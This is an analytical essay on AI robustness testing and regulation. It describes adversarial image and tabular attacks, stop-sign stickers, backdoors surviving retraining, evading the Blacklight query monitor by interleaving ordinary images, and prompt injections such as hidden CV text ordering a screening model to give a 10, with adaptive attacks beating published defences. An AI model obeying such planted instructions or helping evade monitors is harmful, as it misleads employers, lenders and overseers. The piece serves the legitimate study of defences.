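They recommend describing the attacker's goals and abilities in relation to the whole system, and estimating the cost of both the attack and the defence, including labour. They also want companies to offer bug bounties and publish outlines of their systems. Their most contentious recommendation is to value defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The long record of broken defences seems to count against this, but an upload form that compresses images could stop a fraudster who knows nothing about gradients, even if it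 failed against Athalye and colleagues. A provider could reasonably rely on such a defence if it reported which attacker the defence was meant to stop.

### What the attacker has to do first

Some of the criticism comes from inside IBM, where ART began. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue that researchers expect near-perfection from defences but accept attacks that depend on implausible assumptions. They point out that all 31 evasion defences in ART either filter a model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate under attack. None of these defences would, for example, lock the account of a customer who sends fifty nearly identical loan applications.

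Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital. A doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's record without a good reason, and makes other requests to hide this from a model that flags unusual access. The attack assumes this person can inspect the model and knows all or part of the access log, which has about 82,000 entries a week. By the critics' calculation, even the partial version requires knowing nearly 25,000 entries, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. The attacker would probably need help from the IT department, whose staff could bypass the detector altogether.

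*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* also tests how easily an attack can be detected while the attacker is still preparing it. The researchers attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model 100 times with PGD and 100 times with the Square Attack. Every attempt succeeded when nothing stopped the attacker from querying the model. They then added a monitor called Blacklight, which compares each new query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it is suspiciously similar to any of them. With Blacklight running, PGD succeeded 7 times out of 100 and the Square Attack 13 times.

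An attacker who suspects that a monitor is in use can mix ordinary images into the attack queries. With 35 of these between attack steps, PGD succeeded 25 times and the Square Attack 23, and with more than 35 the attacker nearly always succeeded. This takes many more queries and a good guess about how far back the monitor checks, so the monitor at least slows the attacker down. It does not change the model's robust accuracy. However, a monitor can check only the queries that reach the deployed system, and an attacker who prepares the input on a similar model may need to send just one.

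### Large changes and physical objects

A phishing page has to get past the detector and look right to the victim, but it doesn't have to be a slightly altered version of anything. A study described in the University of Liechtenstein's *Award for paper presented at the APWG Symposium on eCrime* tested people on real phishing pages that had evaded commercial detectors. Some of the pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. The perturbation budget ε, which measures distance from an original input, doesn't obviously explain why some pages fooled more people than others. The draft European standard has the same problem because it defines an adversarial example in terms of a "small perturbation".

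Attackers can also alter the object that a camera photographs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In every laboratory image and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, the classifier classified it as the wrong sign they had chosen. The stickers were visible, but a driver might take them for graffiti. Tests that add faint noise to the whole image don't cover this kind of attack. ART's adversarial patch is closer, but a realistic test also has to account for distance, viewing angle, light and print quality.

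Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, show how easily a toolkit test can stop representing physical attacks. They used four of ART's evasion attacks on a driving program in a simulated city and found that attacks could make it drive dangerously. The attacks altered each picture between the camera and the network, and one could rotate it by up to 160 degrees. Anyone who can alter a real car's pictures this way already controls part of its software and may have easier ways to cause a crash.

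The researchers left out adversarial patches because they would have had to edit the objects in the simulated city. Even for the simpler attacks, they had to rewrite part of the driving program, because it used the car's speed and a route instruction as well as the picture, and ART's attack function accepted only the picture.

### Why ε means little on a loan application

The values in an image all measure brightness on the same scale, but a loan application contains dollars, months, percentages and menu choices, so a tester has to convert them to a common scale before setting a perturbation budget (ε). In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) rescaled each numerical field in about 396,000 loans from the US company Lending Club so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, and set ε to 0.1.

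On the raw ranges in their data, an ε of 0.1 would mean the following:

| Field | Range in the data | Largest change allowed | What an applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0 to $8,706,582 | $870,658 | Exaggerate, if nobody checks |
| Loan amount | $500 to $40,000 | $3,950 | Ask for less |
| Interest rate | 5.32% to 30.99% | 2.57 points | Nothing, since the lender sets it |
| Length of loan | 36 or 60 months | 2.4 months, which gives a loan that doesn't exist | Choose the other length |
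| Purpose | A list of options, each coded 0 or 1 | No valid change | Choose another option for free |

The median income is $64,000, so this "small" change is more than 13 times what a typical borrower earns in a year. It is that large because of a single reported income of $8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before rescaling, which would have narrowed some ranges. The severity of the test depends on the highest income left in the data, so if a tester removed every income above $250,000, the same ε would allow a change of $25,000.

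The budget also rules out the easiest change. Switching the purpose from "small business" to "home improvement" takes the applicant no effort, but it moves two coded values by 1 each, ten times the limit.

Limiting the attack to fields that applicants control makes it much less effective. Niewzwaag and colleagues scored models by the probability that they rate a random borrower who repaid above a random one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5, and their models scored about 0.90 without an attack. When PGD could alter any field, the score fell to 0.74. When it could alter only four numerical fields that an applicant might plausibly manipulate, including income and existing debt, the three models still scored between 0.86 and 0.87.

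That result is milder, but a lender would still notice it. Under the one-step attack FGSM, the simplest model flagged about 15,900 of 62,600 applications as likely defaults, down from 17,200. The restricted test may also overstate what an attacker could do, because it limits which fields can change but doesn't require them to stay consistent with one another. For example, income and the debt-to-income ratio can't really vary independently.

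After adversarial training, the neural network scored between 0.95 and 0.96 on applications altered by FGSM or PGD, compared with about 0.90 for an undefended one on honest applications. This is suspicious, because disguising borrowers shouldn't make them easier to judge. The attacks were designed to make defaulters look like good borrowers, so the network had probably learned to recognise the disguise, which a different attacker wouldn't use. The training helped much less against random corruption of the data, and Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that defences built around a single attack overstate real-world resilience.

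### What happens when only valid records count

Many of the altered records that attacks produce could not exist. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. An attacker can't build that page, so fooling a model with it shows little about real attacks.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, counted an attack as successful only if the altered record obeyed all the rules of its dataset. For Lending Club loans, they attacked applications that five neural networks had correctly rejected. They compared existing attacks, including LowProFool, which ART offers for tabular data, with their own:

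| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Under LowProFool | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

Four of the five networks had almost no defence against an attacker who kept the records valid. A company that ran only LowProFool and discarded invalid records would still conclude that its model was almost immune.

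The new attack starts with a version of PGD that penalizes rule violations. After each step, it repairs the record by recalculating any field that depends on others. If this fails, a slower search generates many variants of the record and keeps the most promising ones. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules, the gradient method found no successful attacks on any of the five networks, but the search reduced one of them to zero accuracy. Tests that rely only on gradients can therefore miss serious weaknesses in models whose data must satisfy many rules.

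Researchers disagree about whether such rules make models safer. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks succeeded less often when he adjusted altered records to make them valid. Earlier work argued that the rules themselves protect a model, because attacks that followed them succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under the same type of rules with an attack designed for tables. These results are consistent if correcting the records afterward weakens an attack that ignored the rules, while an attack designed for tables can work within them. A low success rate may then mean only that the tester used an attack designed for images.

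Even a valid record can be hard to submit. An income of $90,000 is a valid value, but a bank that asks for payslips will catch an applicant who claims it while earning $50,000. The attacks in these studies also had full access to the model, which a loan applicant doesn't have.

An alternative is to drop ε and count changes to individual fields. Eykholt and colleagues did this with their toolkit URET on five models that approve or reject mortgages, allowing at most two changes among seven fields. The most thorough search changed the decision for 58% of applications on the most resistant model, 92% on another and 100% on the other three, usually with a single change. However, the seven fields included age, gender and race. If changing an applicant's race changes the decision, the lender has a discrimination problem that is probably more urgent than fraud. Eykholt and colleagues also noted in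 2023 that ART didn't support custom rules about how fields relate to one another.

### Attacks on the software and sensors around the model

MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a public knowledge base of attacks on AI called ATLAS. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examines four of its cases:

| Target | The opening | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a facial recognition company | A badly configured server exposed source code and passwords | Downloading information about the model and preparing attacks in private |
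| Proofpoint, an email security company | The system attached the model's scores to the emails it scanned | Training a copy and designing emails to evade the original |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | The online service answered as many queries as anyone sent | Training a copy and disguising malware |
| A Chinese facial recognition system | A modified phone bypassed its own camera | Submitting deepfakes and issuing false tax invoices |

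Only the tax fraud was the work of criminals. Researchers found the other three openings, in Kaspersky's case by testing their own company's product.

In the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases in the table, the researchers trained a substitute model and attacked it, which ART can do. They could do so only because Proofpoint included its scores in emails and the Kaspersky service didn't limit queries. Removing the scores would have made the Proofpoint attack much harder, but a toolkit report would have shown no improvement because the model would have been the same.

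The camera case is different because the fraudsters replaced the input rather than subtly altering it. A toolkit normally starts with genuine photographs and changes them slightly, so a facial recognition model with excellent robust accuracy could still accept a convincing deepfake. To stop this attack, the provider would have to check that the picture came from the phone's camera.

### Tampered models and data from suppliers

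Few providers build everything themselves. A company might download a pre-trained network and retrain it on its own data without ever seeing the original training set. In the BadNets experiments, which produced the stop sign backdoor described earlier, Gu and colleagues also put a backdoor into a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived the retraining and reduced accuracy by an average of 25% when the trigger was present.

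ART's poisoning attacks insert a backdoor that the tester has chosen, so they don't show whether a supplier has already tampered with the model. The library also includes methods for detecting poisoned data, but the provider may not have the supplier's data. Abad and colleagues found that backdoor defences can fail when the dataset changes.

Attackers can also get in through ordinary software. In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to the Python package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models. People who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux over about five days could receive the malicious package, which copied files and passwords from their computers. The attacker did not need to know anything about machine learning. The flaw in ART that lets a malicious model file run code on the tester's machine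 is the same kind of problem, and a company could be exposed to it by testing a supplier's model for robustness.

### How often do these attacks happen?

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on deployed AI systems. Surveys mostly measure what practitioners know and worry about, not how often anyone attacks their systems. Surveys cited in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* suggest that many practitioners are unaware of evasion attacks or unconcerned about them, and often lack a clear idea of how they work. A 2020 Microsoft survey found more concern in industry, but Eykholt and colleagues note that most of the businesses in it were unprepared to secure their AI systems and lacked the tools to do so. Such a company could fail to notice an attack and report in a survey that it had not been attacked.

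Apruzzese and colleagues trace their project to a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners by Kathrin Grosse. At the seminar, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". In 2024, Grosse and her colleagues published a database of 32 AI security incidents, a tiny number given how many companies use AI. Simonetto and colleagues cite that work as evidence that real evasion attacks happen.

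*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Intruders can't see the model's gradients, and these systems don't accept queries from outsiders. Simple changes made blindly take less effort and require no knowledge of the model.

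Late in 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had it produce millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women. It was one of the largest abuses of a deployed AI system that year, and according to Zhang and colleagues, users simply prompted the system to do it. X responded by moderating certain image edits more strictly. A robustness toolkit would have detected no fault, because the model was interpreting the pictures correctly.

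These records probably miss many attacks. If a fraudster gets a loan by exploiting a weakness in the bank's model and then disappears, the bank sees an ordinary default. To detect the attack, it would have to keep the application, suspect manipulation and look for similar cases. A company that does discover an attack has reasons to keep quiet, including its reputation and the risk that others will copy the method. Public databases therefore over-represent attacks that caused a scandal or that researchers carried out for publication.

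Under-reporting affects gradient attacks more than most because they are designed so that people don't notice them. Faint noise in a picture is harder to find afterwards than a misspelled company name on a phishing page. The absence of gradient attacks from the records is still some evidence that they are rare, especially since simple methods keep working, but it is weak evidence that they will stay rare once providers have blocked those methods.

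### When a toolkit's attack works on a deployed system

An attacker can sometimes fool a model without its gradients by using those of a similar model. Eykholt and colleagues altered 38 malicious programs to evade a publicly available detector, using only changes meant to keep the programs working. They then uploaded the altered programs to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus products, none of which had been available to them during the attack. The average detection rate fell from 82% for the original programs to 58% for the altered ones, and one product caught only 6% of the altered programs.

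Gradient tests can also be useful when attackers don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may prefer trial and error, and suggests they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. On this view, gradients mostly help a white-box test find weaknesses faster than an outsider might. This argument is strongest if the test allows only changes that the outsider could make.

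The strongest recent evidence that the toolkit's assumed attacker is realistic comes from Zhang and colleagues, who transferred PGD attacks from public image models to commercial chatbots. They tested six chatbot models, usually with a perturbation limit (ε) of 8/255, the same as in the main CIFAR-10 ranking.

In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to make the models associate them with the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and a Gemini 3 model 100%. In another test, they made 90 altered portraits of ten public figures. Four models failed to recognise the real person 84% to 96% of the time, but named the person the researchers had chosen only 22% to 54% of the time. Hiding an identity is evidently much easier than faking a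 particular one, so a test that reports only one of these rates could be misleading.

The same method led shopping assistants to recommend a cheap watch over a much better one, and got explicit pictures past two commercial filters. It worked less well on pictures with prominent text, because the models could often read the words correctly. For photographs of medicine packages, the researchers raised ε to 32/255. Even the changes made at lower ε could be visible in high-resolution pictures. The researchers also picked suitable pictures by hand, though a real attacker could do the same and test several versions in private before publishing one that worked.

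Zhang and colleagues don't report any criminal use of the method, and they didn't test it on a recruitment or credit-scoring product. But a high-risk system that reads photographs or scanned documents may well contain an image model similar to the public ones. Monitoring for suspicious queries would offer little protection, because the attacker runs the 15,000 steps of PGD on their own computer and may send the finished picture only once. For such a system, a PGD test with a small ε represents an attack an outsider could plausibly carry out.

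## Do the toolkits for language models and agents do better?

Toolkits for language models cover attacks that ART leaves out, but many of their ready-made tests use fixed attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that a defence could pass such tests almost perfectly and still fail against an attacker who adapted to it.

Suppose a company sells software for recruitment, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, in which a language model scores each CV from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line that the recruiter can't see, telling the model to give the CV a 10. If the model obeys, the applicant has beaten the system by prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain that this works because current models can't perfectly separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

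A jailbreak differs from a planted instruction because the user attacks the model, usually to get content that its developer has tried to block. A recruiter has little reason to jailbreak their own screening software, but an applicant has an obvious reason to plant instructions in a CV. Shi and colleagues point out that even a model that never produced offensive content could obey a planted instruction, because the instruction looks like any other request. A good score on jailbreak tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist instructions planted in CVs.

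### Why the older test design doesn't fit

In an image test, the perturbation budget ε keeps the altered picture close enough to the original that the correct answer stays the same. Text has no natural ε. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. An applicant, however, could hide a page of instructions in an application without changing their qualifications. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers testing language models almost always let the attacker write anything. Without a limit, there is no defined set of changes for a certificate to cover, and developers can't train the model against the worst allowed change, as they do for images.

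Many tasks also lack a single correct answer. Two sensible recruiters might give the same CV a 6 and a 7, so a tester can't just count wrong scores. Jailbreak tests are even harder to score, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early testers searched the output for particular phrases, and most now ask a second language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with such judges. Many count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker can also fool the judge. And if a product filters its outputs with a model similar to the judge, the product may score almost perfectly because both models miss the same attacks.

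White-box access helps less with language models than with image classifiers. Gradient-based methods find attacks on image classifiers much better than people do, but they work poorly on text, where the attacker has to swap whole words instead of adjusting pixel values slightly. According to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. A company therefore can't assume that a white-box test of its own product is the strongest test available.

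ART's tests for poisoning and inference also become impractical. Retraining a large language model to test for a backdoor can cost millions of dollars, and membership inference is hard to test because developers rarely publish their training data. Membership is also hard to define, since a model may be able to summarize a Harry Potter novel because its training data included reviews of the book, even if it didn't include the book itself. If a recruitment company rents its model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, making earlier test results obsolete.

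### Is the field making any progress?

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research on attacks and defences may fail to produce meaningful progress. They argue that ten years of work haven't solved even the simple problem of defending against small changes to images, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They want researchers to state their purpose. In their view, demonstrating a real vulnerability can be useful even when nobody can quantify the harm, but research aimed at scientific understanding should focus on narrow, precisely defined problems.

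Rando and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. This may well be true, but it doesn't make the results any easier to measure. Another is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that companies can protect users by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret, but warn that this stops outsiders from testing the system rigorously. They think newer models are probably harder to break with average attacks, but that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

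Their case is weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. They acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making a model send an email, so a tester can check directly whether the attack worked. CV screening is similar, because the applicant wants a higher score and a tester can compare the scores with and without the hidden line.

### Where the toolkits get their attacks

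NVIDIA's garak works like the scanners that look for weaknesses in computer networks. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes "probes" that send up to thousands of prompts per run and "detectors" that check the responses. Many of the prompts come from research papers or from jailbreaks circulating online. One probe uses characters that a model can read but a person can't see, which is close to the applicant's trick. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page for version 0.18.0 lists more than 190 probes, with tags linking them to several risk lists, including one based on the EU AI Act. The tags help organise a report but don't create a presumption of conformity.

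Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a workbench for red teamers. It includes a collection of fixed prompts and templates, along with tools that translate, rephrase or encode them (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). It can also set one language model to attack another over a long conversation, in which the attacker adapts its approach. In a demonstration, an attacking model based on GPT-4o extracted the passwords from the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a chatbot built for practising such attacks. Microsoft's red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a shift from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support.

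Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming. The foundation's *aiverify moonshot* page lists prompt templates and "attack modules", which generate new prompts using published techniques. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* that it will release its recommended tests through Moonshot. A national pilot suggests that software won't be enough. The Straits Times reported that the pilot had found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

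AgentDojo is a research benchmark for agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending an email or moving money. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases set in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, and one of the emails or files it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to follow the planted instructions doesn't show that it is secure. The UK government's testing library includes AgentDojo, and according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart.

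### How they decide whether an attack worked

| Tool | What decides whether an attack worked | Fixed parts | Ways to produce new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Keyword rules and trained classifiers | Probes that send a set list of prompts | Probes that react to the model's responses |
| PyRIT | Rules, classifiers, a language model or a person | Prompt collections and templates | Conversations run by an attacking model |
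| Moonshot | Graded benchmarks, or the tester's reading of the responses | Benchmarks and prompt templates | Attack modules |
| AgentDojo | Code that checks what the agent did | The attacks supplied with it | Attacks that the tester adds |

The keyword rules are the crudest detectors. One of garak's looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule recognises only a single known problem. It would probably miss a successful attack on the CV software, where the only sign is an inflated score.

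*AgentDojo* (2024) avoids this problem by pairing each attacker's goal with a short program that checks whether the agent achieved it, for example by sending the money. A recruitment company could write a similar check for its scores, but it would first have to build recruitment tasks, because AgentDojo has none.

The number of repeats matters too, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. If the tries are independent, a planted instruction that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of working at least once in five tries. One that works 1% of the time has a 5% chance, so the test would usually miss it. But if an applicant sent a CV containing that 1% instruction to 100 employers with the same software, it would have a 63% chance of working at least once.

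A newer model won't necessarily resist attacks better. In NVIDIA's example, a version of ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an older model, possibly because it was better at decoding them. Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the team's adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

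They tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's. They first ran a fixed attack supplied with the benchmark, then an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario and learn from its responses. The search counted as successful in a scenario if any attempt worked. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a specially trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

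| Defence | How it works | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 39% | 15% | 90% |
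| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues measured the fixed-attack figures themselves, and their results can differ from the published ones. Meta SecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2%. Even against the fixed attack, several defences did barely better than no defence, so a low rate published for one model may not carry over to another. The adaptive attack also needed few queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

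The GPT-5 Mini results are the best argument against relying on static tests. With no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, so the model would have had a perfect score on a static test. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding Spotlighting reduced this to 47%, so a defence can still help when the attacker's budget is limited. Nasr and colleagues expect that running more searches in parallel would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

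They tested the other four defences on different benchmarks. Attacks on the two meant to stop jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. An attack on StruQ, which is meant to stop prompt injection, succeeded in every case they tried.

The test of the fourth defence, Data Sentinel, is the closest to CV screening because the attacker wanted to change a judgement rather than trigger an action. The model was supposed to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative, but the attacker added text that made it sort them into spam and normal messages instead. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but it missed this one every time. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

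People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes failed during the contest, so human judges had to decide appeals.

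### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models without the extra safeguards that surround the public product. In each test, an invented user had mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event. The email or event contained planted instructions, and the attack succeeded if Gemini sent the detail to the attacker. The attacker couldn't see the conversation, so the same instructions had to work on many conversations that the researchers hadn't used to prepare them. In every setting, at least one of the three automated attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 more than 70% of the time. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to prepare.

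They then tried eight add-on defences. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adaptive attack did at least as well as one prepared on the undefended model. It did worse in the other eight, and the researchers suspect that the defences gave the attack misleading feedback, much as hidden gradients do in image models. A careful tester would therefore run both kinds of attack.

For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model itself on large numbers of successful attacks. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 now succeeded only 18% of the time. New attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 gave a less encouraging result:

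| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, which is real progress. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and TAP still succeeded more than half the time on email and nearly always on the calendar. This fits Rando and colleagues' distinction between average and worst-case attacks. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

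Unlike most of the adversarial training on images, this training seems to have done little harm to ordinary performance. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, although a single leaderboard might not show a decline in a particular skill.

Combining defences helped a good deal. When the researchers added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could stop users from sharing such information when they want to. The 6.2% figure may also be optimistic. Nasr and colleagues later tested Prompt Sandwiching, which also puts trusted text after the untrusted text, and beat it at least 95% of the time on three of four models.

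### What would a good score mean for CV screening?

None of these studies tested a recruitment product, and their attackers had advantages that a job applicant lacks. An applicant normally submits a CV once per job and sees only whether they get an interview, whereas contest participants could try repeatedly and watch the agent's reasoning and actions. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "thinking" mode without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. That is a large difference for someone with one attempt, even though MELON failed in 89% of scenarios when the automated search had up to 800 attempts. But in the same challenge, GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting did slightly worse with MELON than without it.

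If the recruitment software runs on a model that anyone can rent, an applicant can make extra attempts by practising on that model in private. So can somebody who sells ready-made hidden text to thousands of applicants. A defence that looks excellent when a report counts individual submissions can look useless when the report counts scenarios in which at least one of 800 attempts worked.

Filters are a particular problem in recruitment because they can reject honest applicants. Shi and colleagues tested a filter for improbable sequences of words, set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. If a similar filter had the same error rate on CVs, an employer with 100,000 honest applicants would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them and stop few determined cheats.

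The system can also decide on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out these defences because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though they note that such defences suit only some tasks. In recruitment software, this design could prevent a CV from making the system email other applicants' details to a stranger. It wouldn't protect the applicant's score, which has to depend on the CV's contents.

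Recruitment software that acts as an agent gives attackers more openings. It might read a CV, look up the applicant's website and exchange emails with them, and the CV, website or emails could all contain planted instructions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards. They find the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to agents, though robustness comes closest. A provider could test its agent thoroughly with AgentDojo before launch, then connect it to a new source of text a month later and create an opening that the test didn't cover.

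## Do testing mandates make systems more secure?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a robustness-testing mandate makes AI systems more secure. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there are no results to study. In other fields, mandatory tests seem to help against the attacks they include, but the evidence is thin, and attackers can switch to methods the tests leave out.

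### The case for a mandate

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* defends requirements that a provider must meet before selling a high-risk system. It compares the Act with an industrial safety principle that requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Harmonised standards give companies a shared benchmark for good practice.

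The same reasoning supports a common minimum for attack testing. An employer who buys CV-screening software can't easily tell whether the developer tested it against attacks. A developer who skips the tests can charge less, and a careful developer gets no reward for the extra work. A mandate removes the advantage of skipping tests, but only if it specifies the attacks, the perturbation budget ε and what counts as passing. Article 9 of the Act leaves those choices to the provider.

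A mandate could also stop the easiest attacks. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, is similarly meant to block attacks that use tools anyone can find online. The comparison works well for AI systems that read photographs or scanned documents, since Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial chatbots with ordinary PGD. But an ART test with a small ε doesn't cover a false loan purpose or a line of hidden text in a CV, so a toolkit mandate would leave systems that read loan applications or CVs exposed to the easiest attacks.

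Perhaps the strongest argument for a mandate is that it makes providers check their models for weaknesses. A company that has never run an attack may not know that its model is as fragile as the undefended classifiers on RobustBench. After finding out, it might still decide not to retrain the model, because robust models are often less accurate on normal inputs. But it could send more cases to a person or stop the software from approving anything automatically.

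Test records can also help regulators and courts. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A patient injured because someone tampered with an X-ray classifier could therefore use the developer's test records to support a claim. A rejected job applicant could not use these rules, which cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed opportunity. But a company that expects a court to read its results also has a reason to choose weak attacks that won't leave an embarrassing record.

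### The case against

The main worry is false assurance. The undefended GPT-5 Mini agent that Nasr and colleagues tested resisted a fixed attack every time but usually failed against an adaptive one. A buyer who saw only the first result might reasonably let the agent work unsupervised, and would then be worse off than a buyer who had seen no result. Teichmann accepts that compliance doesn't mean zero risk. A report can state which attacks the tester ran and how much the attacker knew. Those details help a regulator with technical staff but probably help a personnel department less, since most buyers will just check whether the system passed.

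Developers can also tune a product to the test. In the best-known case, Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly during it. American regulators found in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI developer could get a similar result without cheating. If developers know the test is PGD at an ε of 8/255, the natural response is to train the model on exactly that attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues' credit-scoring network shows the risk, since its training helped much less against random corruption than against the attacks it had trained on. Changing the attacks from year to year would make such tuning harder, but would also make results harder to compare.

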